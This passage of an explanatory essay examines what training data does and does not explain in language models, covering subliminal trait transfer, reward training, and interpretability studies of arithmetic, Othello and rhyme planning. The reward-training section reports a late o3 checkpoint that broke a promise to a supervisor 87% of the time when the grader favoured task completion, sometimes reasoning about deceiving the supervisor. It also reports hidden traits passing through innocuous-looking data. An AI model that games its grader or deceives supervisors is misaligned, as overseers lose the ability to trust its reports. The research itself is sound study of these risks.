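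Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed some hint about owls by reading many of the examples themselves and asking language models to detect the trait, but neither method found it reliably. Better evidence against a missed hint is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. A hint that meant "owl" in any ordinary sense should have affected both.

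As an exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore says that the two base models must be the same "or behaviourally matched". *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer between different base models.

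A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why a shared starting point might matter. Suppose both start at 0, the numbers the model writes depend on *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Someone makes a teacher by raising *a* to 1, which also changes the numbers it writes, since *a* + *b* is now 1. A student that starts with both parameters at 0 is then trained to imitate those numbers. Both parameters affect the numbers equally, so training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although its training never involved owls. In a different model, whose liking for owls is *a* − *b*, the same training would leave it at 0.

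Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If a teacher and student start with the same parameters, one small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The reason is fairly simple when training minimises squared error. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that produced the teacher, and let J record how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

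Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. But the theorem covers only one small step, and a teacher that is prompted, rather than trained, to love owls has the same parameters as the untrained student. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain the main experiment.

Researchers disagree about what that is. One proposal is that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, including some numbers. Another focuses on the rare places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a third, in which the instruction to love owls acts roughly like a fixed push to the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning builds that push into the student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that adding random noise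 to the parameters of both teacher and student made the transfer about twice as strong, which suggests that parameter details with no particular meaning play a part.

The training method also matters. Feng and colleagues trained two student models from the same base model on the same 25,800 number sequences, which came from a teacher model that favoured cats. They updated all of one student's parameters, and that student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. The other student named the cat 87% of the time after they froze its original parameters and trained only a very small addition to them. They chose the best learning rate for each method, so a poor learning rate doesn't explain the difference. The first method could also transmit preferences, but it needed far more data. The researchers think that restricting the changes favours simpler solutions, and that a general preference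 for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than many separate adjustments.

Both students trained on identical numbers, so the numbers alone can't explain why only one of them came to prefer cats. Even a perfect description of the dataset wouldn't explain it, because the result also depends on the model that learns from the data and on how it learns. Counting can't explain it either, because the numbers contain no questions about animals and so give no empirical distribution for the answer, just as the small corpus gave none for the otter.

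The data still helped cause the preference, because changing the numbers changed the answers. In the owl experiment, the comparison students had the same base model and the same training, and only the source of their numbers was different. Pretraining also contributed, since the student must have learned there what an owl is. The origin claim is therefore true of these students, but nobody could have established it by reading the data. One would have to know which model wrote the numbers, so the *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data come from, as well as how the models behave.

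## Models trained further by reward on their own outputs

The students in the owl experiment learned from numbers another model had written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it writes itself during training. Developers train reasoning models such as o1 and o3 this way after pretraining, so these models learn from more than a fixed corpus.

### How training by reward works

Developers start with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. The program, called the grader, scores each attempt, often with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted model writes the next batch of attempts, and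 the process repeats for hundreds of steps or more.

A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. In its simplest form,

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of its group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm raises or lowers the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

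Each step is a bit like pretraining on a tiny corpus, because it changes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. But the model has just written this corpus itself, the grader determines whether the step makes each text more or less likely and how strongly, and the next step uses a new corpus. Nobody needs to have written a solution to any of the problems. Developers could save every attempt and count how often something appears, but the attempts at step 500 come from the model as it was after step 499, so these counts mostly reflect what the model had already learned.

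### From one in a thousand to the usual answer

Suppose a model solves a certain problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and the other 999 attempts use a plausible but wrong method. Suppose also that each round of reward training doubles the odds of a correct solution, which start at 1 to 999. After 10 rounds the odds are 1,024 to 999, so slightly more than half of the attempts are correct, and after 15 rounds 97% are.

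The corpus explains why the model could write the correct solution, and probably why the solution is in English and uses ordinary algebra. The reward, not the corpus, explains why this solution became the usual one, because a model trained only on the corpus used the wrong method 999 times out of 1,000. If the grader's answer key had contained the wrong answer, the same model would have ended up using the wrong method even more often. If the correct solution's original probability of 1 in 1,000 matched the frequencies in the corpus, training on the reward moved the model away from those frequencies by raising the probability to 97%.

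This result depended on the model's starting point as well as the reward. If the correct solution had begun with a probability of one in a billion, 100,000 training attempts would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it even once.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested both halves of this explanation with a corpus they generated. It held 9 million text games in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key usually opens the chest but sometimes jams, and in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. The player in the corpus switched tools with a probability equal to the chance that the lock had changed, given the failures so far. When the lock changed in 5% of games, the player switched 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two.

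Small models trained on these games switched 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, so the statistical-match claim was almost exactly true of them. Reward training then moved both rates away from those in the corpus. The rate after one failure, when trying the key again is the better choice, fell to 10%, and the rate after two, when switching is better, rose to 77%.

The researchers also made early switching rarer in the corpus. When the corpus showed a switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 reward-training runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and the reward made switching even less common. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1 in 232 rate.

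The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. If the same threshold applied to the solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a run with groups of 16 would need about 35,000 attempts at such problems. However, the threshold is specific to this game, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. Near the threshold, most runs learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none, and which of these happened looked random.

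### Many attempts at each problem

The model could write everything in the example before the reward training. Researchers disagree about whether such training ever does more than make these solutions common.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reward training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 difficult mathematics problems that they kept out of its reward training.

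| Steps of reward training | Solved in a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reward training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model, before reward training, solved 23, and a reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of them.

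With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that this kind of reward training makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already produce, without giving them new ones. Training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one did increase the number of problems the small model could solve.

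This is good evidence that much of the improvement in these models came from reweighting. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* supports the same conclusion with a different method. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the reward-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Substitutions at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the improvement in accuracy. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. The base model wrote the rest of each solution, though each substituted token also affected what it wrote next.

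However, counting the problems a model solves in 256 attempts is an imperfect test of what it can do. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256. If reward training raises its success rate to one in ten, it will almost certainly solve the problem, which would look like a new ability even though the model could already solve it occasionally. The total can also hide gains, because losses on other problems can offset them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable.

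### Abilities beyond the base model

A better test uses problems that the corpus can't have covered. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language for puzzles in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle. Rewarding only fully correct programs didn't help, since there were none to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which still produced almost no fully correct programs, before returning to rewarding only those. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

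Even zero successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 4,000, so this doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve them. But a corpus that contained no programs in the language can hardly explain near-perfect performance. The partial credit also mattered, because it gave more reward to failed programs that were closer to working.

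Other studies tested whether reward can teach models to combine skills they already have. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that it can. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains, but only if the model had already trained on some two-part examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

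*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations, so they knew what the corpus covered. On problems of that length, reward training improved accuracy on a single attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts, much as in the earlier study of Qwen. When the models were rewarded on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, they also learned to solve problems with 15 to 20. Rewarding them on problems that were far too hard did not have this effect. Reward training also helped with word problems about an unfamiliar subject if simple examples about that subject made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if they made up 0.1%.

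Both views are right about some tasks. If a model can already solve nearly all the problems in a test given enough attempts, reward training can only make its successes more frequent. Reward training can extend what the model does if the task leaves room for improvement and the model sometimes succeeds, or at least earns partial credit. The newest experiment, with the keys and hammers, shows that how rare those successes can be depends on how long developers are willing to train. All these experiments used models much weaker than those behind the new mathematical proofs, and longer reward training might produce solutions that these runs missed.

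Evidence from studies of model internals is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changed the models' output probabilities but did not reshape their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds 13 internal patterns associated with reasoning that were negligible early in training and significant by the end. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

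A method learned through reward may not carry over to new problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, rewarded a model for working out which inputs to a small program would produce a given output. On problems like those in training, the model reasoned backwards from the output 85% of the time and was about 90% accurate. On three harder sets of problems, it reasoned backwards less than half the time and often tried one input after another until it ran out of space. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the least familiar set. A second model, whose training also included problems with only one solution, did about equally well on the familiar problems and much better on the harder ones. High reward in training therefore didn't determine which method a model would use on other problems.

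### A tendency that grew during one training run

Developers intend a grader to stand in for what they want. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The second model's tendency is called reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two kinds of model. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the others work at OpenAI.

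They took four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so there was no described behaviour to imitate. The measure was

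grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the grader prefers the opposite

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. Similar gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to complete its task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership again disagree, with one wanting the task completed by any means and the other wanting honesty.

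| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was about to deceive the supervisor.

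The increase was smaller in two of the four main coding tests, and the evidence there was mixed. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient. When they tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but it did badly on a model trained to please users. The results cover one training run and particular kinds of task, and the versions tested had not been through the safety training that a released model gets.

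All four versions had the same pretraining, so human-written text can't by itself explain why the late version was so much more sensitive to the grader. People have written about broken promises and pleasing examiners, and a model probably needs such text to learn what a grader is, but the early version had learned from it too. The difference came from the reward training, which includes the tasks, the scores and the model's own attempts. The origin claim can still be true if "the data" includes all of these, but then it doesn't support the conclusion that the model's tendencies are just those of the people who wrote the corpus.

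A tendency like this can grow even if the grader never checks for it. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed, and half of the successes but only a quarter of the failures include reasoning about what the grader will check. That reasoning then appears in 30% of attempts. If training doubles the weight of the successes, the share rises to 33%, and with enough further rounds to nearly half. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed this effect in a simulation where a trait spread because it was correlated with reward, although the reward did not depend on it. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread. *Physics of RL* argues from a mathematical toy model that more varied tasks should favour reward-seeking, because trying to work out what the grader wants can help in all of them, while most other tricks help in only a few. If that is right, a developer could not find the tendency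 by reading the corpus or the grader's rules, and would have to test the model during training.

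## Finding the computation inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a model's train times whether it carries the hour or looks up answers in a stored table, but they might be able to tell from its internal calculations. With access to the model, they can record every number it computes between the prompt and the output, so in principle none of the calculation is hidden. But there are a great many of these numbers, and none is labeled. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what they do.

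### Reading activations and changing them

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Attention heads in the layer move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer also contains thousands of simple units, called neurons, which transform the information at each token separately.

The easiest way to look for information in the activations is with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict something from them. For example, a researcher could run a chatbot on thousands of questions about train journeys, save the activations at one layer just before it answers, and train a probe to predict the arrival time. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain enough information to predict the arrival time.

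This doesn't show that the model uses that information. The question states the departure time and the length of the journey, so a powerful probe could learn to add them itself from activations that merely preserve the question. Garg (2026) lists two further problems in *How High Is 0.6?*: probes can score well even on networks with random parameters, and a model may carry information that has no effect on its output.

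Garg therefore compares each probe's score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows:

share of the gap covered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some well-known results look much weaker on this measure. Earlier probes identified a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier Garg trained, which only counts n-grams in the conversation, scored 92% to 98%. Other results hold up, such as those for probes that had learned to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. These probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier trained on the wording of the number statements did no better than chance. The wording can't explain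 the probes' accuracy, though the model might still not use the information they detect.

To test whether a model uses a component's activity, researchers have to change that activity. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", but replace the component's activity with its activity from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the replacement makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, the component matters for the answer. Repeating this for every component gives a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. To check a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

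### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of what such work can establish. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network could fit the training pairs perfectly in at least two ways, by storing about 3,800 separate answers or by learning to add. Both give nearly the same training loss, but only addition gives the right answers for the other 70% of pairs. The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on most of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

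Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles, and gives the highest score to the number at the combined angle. The same method works for a clock with twelve hours, where each hour is 30 degrees. Take 7 + 8, which should give 3. The 7 becomes 210 degrees and the 8 becomes 240 degrees, and each is stored as a cosine and a sine:

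cos 210° = −0.866, sin 210° = −0.5

cos 240° = −0.5, sin 240° = −0.866

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total angle by multiplying these numbers:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is three o'clock. The total of 450 degrees is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the method needs no separate step for passing twelve.

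To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate C:

score = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others, but 2 and 4 still score 0.87. The network solves this problem by also using angles that turn faster. If each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, neighbouring hours are far apart on the circle, and adding the two scores makes the right answer stand out:

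| Candidate | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The problem is worse with 113 numbers, because at one turn of the circle the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The network used five speeds.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Of the 512 neurons in the network, 433 closely followed simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single speed. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with the formulas, accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the five speeds in the output scores, the network's loss fell by 70%. When they removed the directions in its activity that carry the five speeds, the network did worse than random guessing.

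They also checked when the method appeared during training. At first, removing the five speeds did not hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was using stored answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them hurt performance more and more, though the unaltered network's accuracy on both the training pairs and new pairs barely changed. The network was gradually replacing stored answers with the circular method. Its accuracy on new pairs rose only afterwards, when training removed what was left of the stored answers.

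So for thousands of passes the mechanism changed while the behaviour stayed the same. Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, drove the change, because the circular method needs smaller parameters than the stored answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never switched. The delay also depended on the data, and disappeared when training included enough pairs. But nobody could have worked out from a list of sums that a network would use trigonometry. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

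### A model of a board

An experiment with the board game Othello was one of the first to test whether a model trained only to continue sequences also represents what the sequences describe. In Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so legality depends on the current colours of discs that may have been flipped several times.

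Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was given as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

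They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best had an error rate of 1.7%, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of the time. For the intervention, they adjusted the activations until the probe predicted a different colour for one disc, and checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The average would have been 2.68 if the adjustment had not affected the model's predictions.

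The researchers also altered boards into positions that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The model's moves fitted these boards too, with 0.06 errors on average. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model predicts moves by counting what follows a context, since no legal game would supply those counts. It is also a counterexample to the claim that a model trained only on marks must compute only with marks.

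The original probe was a small neural network, and simpler linear probes did badly. Garg found that a program that knows who placed each disc but ignores all flips gets 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for a linear probe. In a later study, a linear probe instead predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. It scored 99%, well above Garg's baseline of 81%. The model apparently tracks flips, but represents the board from the perspective of the player about to move.

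It is still unclear how coherent this internal board is. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how an Othello model adapts to new tasks and concluded that it relies more on heuristics than on the state of the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) accepted that Othello-GPT has a world model but noted that it also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", so the world model explains only part of what it does. This second reading seems the most reasonable, because the intervention shows that the model uses information about the board but not that it works the board out by one general method.

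### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things, and researchers disagree about how they do the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find a circuit and estimated that it accounted for 96% of performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough.

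Many of these neurons followed narrow rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made all the answers in that range more probable. Suppose a second neuron does the same for answers from 140 to 165 and a third for answers that end in 8. Then 158 is the only answer that all three make more probable, though none of them has done the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind of rule.

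To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it generally fell less on problems where the rule didn't apply. Each answer depends on several rules, so removing one leaves many answers intact. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

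This fits neither the copying claim nor the idea that the model has learned to subtract as a child does. It seems a model could pick up these rules piecemeal from examples, and in a Pythia model they did accumulate gradually over training. But together they let the model answer problems that the corpus may never have contained. Counting examples in the corpus also wouldn't reveal how the rules fail. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, plenty of its rules applied, but they gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

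*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a rival account. It finds that three mid-sized language models store numbers on a helix and add by rotation, much like the network that learned addition modulo 113. The helix combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating patterns such as the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues regard such patterns as part of a larger mixture of rules. The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number could belong to either. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes how language models do arithmetic as an open question.

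Whichever is right, models seem to reuse the same parts across formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. I find the corrections less persuasive evidence for this than the overlap in neurons. The copied activity came from late layers of a run that had already produced the right answer, so the researchers may simply have copied the answer.

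The most detailed study of the computation inside a commercial chatbot is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. Single neurons in such a model often take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons using 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret, such as one for Texas or one for sums near 92. For a given prompt, their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. The researchers then test the diagram by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

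Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum must end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The lookup is plainly memorised, just as most people have memorised that 6 + 9 = 15, so on this point the study of the model's internals supports an explanation based on training data. But the model also uses the memorised entry in sums it has never seen.

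The same lookup feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where one observation had started at 6 minutes past the hour and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that it would end at minute 45. This is close to the train problem, though it doesn't show how the model would carry an hour. The feature was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers, added to 1959, give the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

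### Two-step facts and planned rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its training data might have mentioned Dallas and Austin together often enough for it to answer without identifying the state. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes.

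To test the longer route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still said Dallas. Zhang and Chen's small transformer had learned single facts but couldn't chain them, whereas this model chained two, at least in this example. It also had the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin that someone who explains outputs by word associations would expect, so the explanations by association and by inference were both true of the same answer.

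The rhyming experiment suggests that a next-token predictor can look ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature produced a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Activating the feature at other tokens had no effect in the one poem where they tested this.

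This is good evidence of planning. Next-token training can favour planning, because a model that has already selected a rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. The corpus contains many poems by people who planned their rhymes, so the data may well explain why the model learned to plan. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

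Internal evidence can also show how known training data had its effect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The habits matched supposed flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". This answer came partly from a weak route through features about the flaws of reward models. Stronger routes ran straight from ordinary recipe features to "chocolate", apparently because training had built the habit in directly. Yet suppressing the features about reward models was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". The training data alone wouldn't have revealed these two kinds of route.

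### Models' reports about their own states

A model's own explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, though asking for one is much easier than tracing the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no such steps. Textbooks and forums are full of that explanation, and the model had learned to give it separately from learning to add.

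The same problem affects anything a model writes about its inner life. People often write about what they notice, want and feel, and machines do the same in plenty of fiction. Training on such text would make a chatbot likely to produce similar reports whether or not they were accurate. Post-training can make it deny having inner states, but those denials aren't much better as evidence. Researchers need to check both kinds of statement against something they can measure or control inside the model.

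In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenter finds a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, adds it to the model's activations during a conversation, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. The model has been told that this may happen, and in control trials nothing is added. When the experimenter injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly identified it. It did this before the injection had affected its output in a way that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own reply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study with the same kind of prompt, counts a reply as a failure if it mentions the right word but denies any injected thought.

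The original study found only that models can sometimes do this. Its production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of a conversation with an open model, Qwen-32B, and asked about them afterwards. By default, the model reported an injection only 0.3% of the time. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's activations showed signs of detection even when it answered no, but these signs weakened in the last few layers. The model had a modest ability to identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 for a perfect report.

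One objection is that an injection may simply push a model towards saying yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this by asking small models questions during the injection, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections made wrong yes answers more likely on these questions too, and stronger injections increased this bias without improving real detection. Control trials without an injection can't rule out this bias, because the injection causes it. But a bias towards yes doesn't explain how a model names the right concept, so correct names are better evidence than detections.

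*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that models are much worse at naming the concept than at detecting that something has changed. They also can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input. Some critics therefore think that models detect a generic anomaly and don't observe their own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection, provided that the change causes the report and doesn't translate directly into the answer. The dispute is partly about what to call introspection, since both sides could agree that a model can detect a real change without identifying it.

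The training data explain why a model has words for noticing a thought, but they contain no information about which concept an experimenter will inject on a particular trial. If the model names the injected concept correctly more often than chance, its answers must therefore depend on its activations at the time. The rest of its report may still come from the training data. Claude described the injected thought as "overly intense", for example, and the study warns that such details may be embellishments with no basis in the model's internal state.

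### How much of the computation researchers have found

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even in those examples, they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The examples show that a model can plan a rhyme or infer a state from a city, but not how often it does.

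The replacement model is only an approximation. It leaves part of the original's activity unexplained, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word over another. In one example about antonyms, an important step worked by changing attention and so didn't appear in the graph. The graph can also show steps that the original model doesn't take. Researchers check for such steps by intervening on the original, but some interventions are weak tests because they hold earlier layers fixed in a way that guarantees part of the expected result. Lindsey and colleagues put most trust in changes to the final output, such as a switch to "Sacramento". Some interventions also require unnaturally strong activations. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength.

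A high score for a circuit needs similarly careful interpretation. The 96% for arithmetic comes from problems that the model had already answered correctly, and it measures how strongly the circuit favours the right answer, not how much of the circuit anyone understands. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for kinds of rule that people would recognise, so they could have missed others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field's standards as still evolving and points to calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

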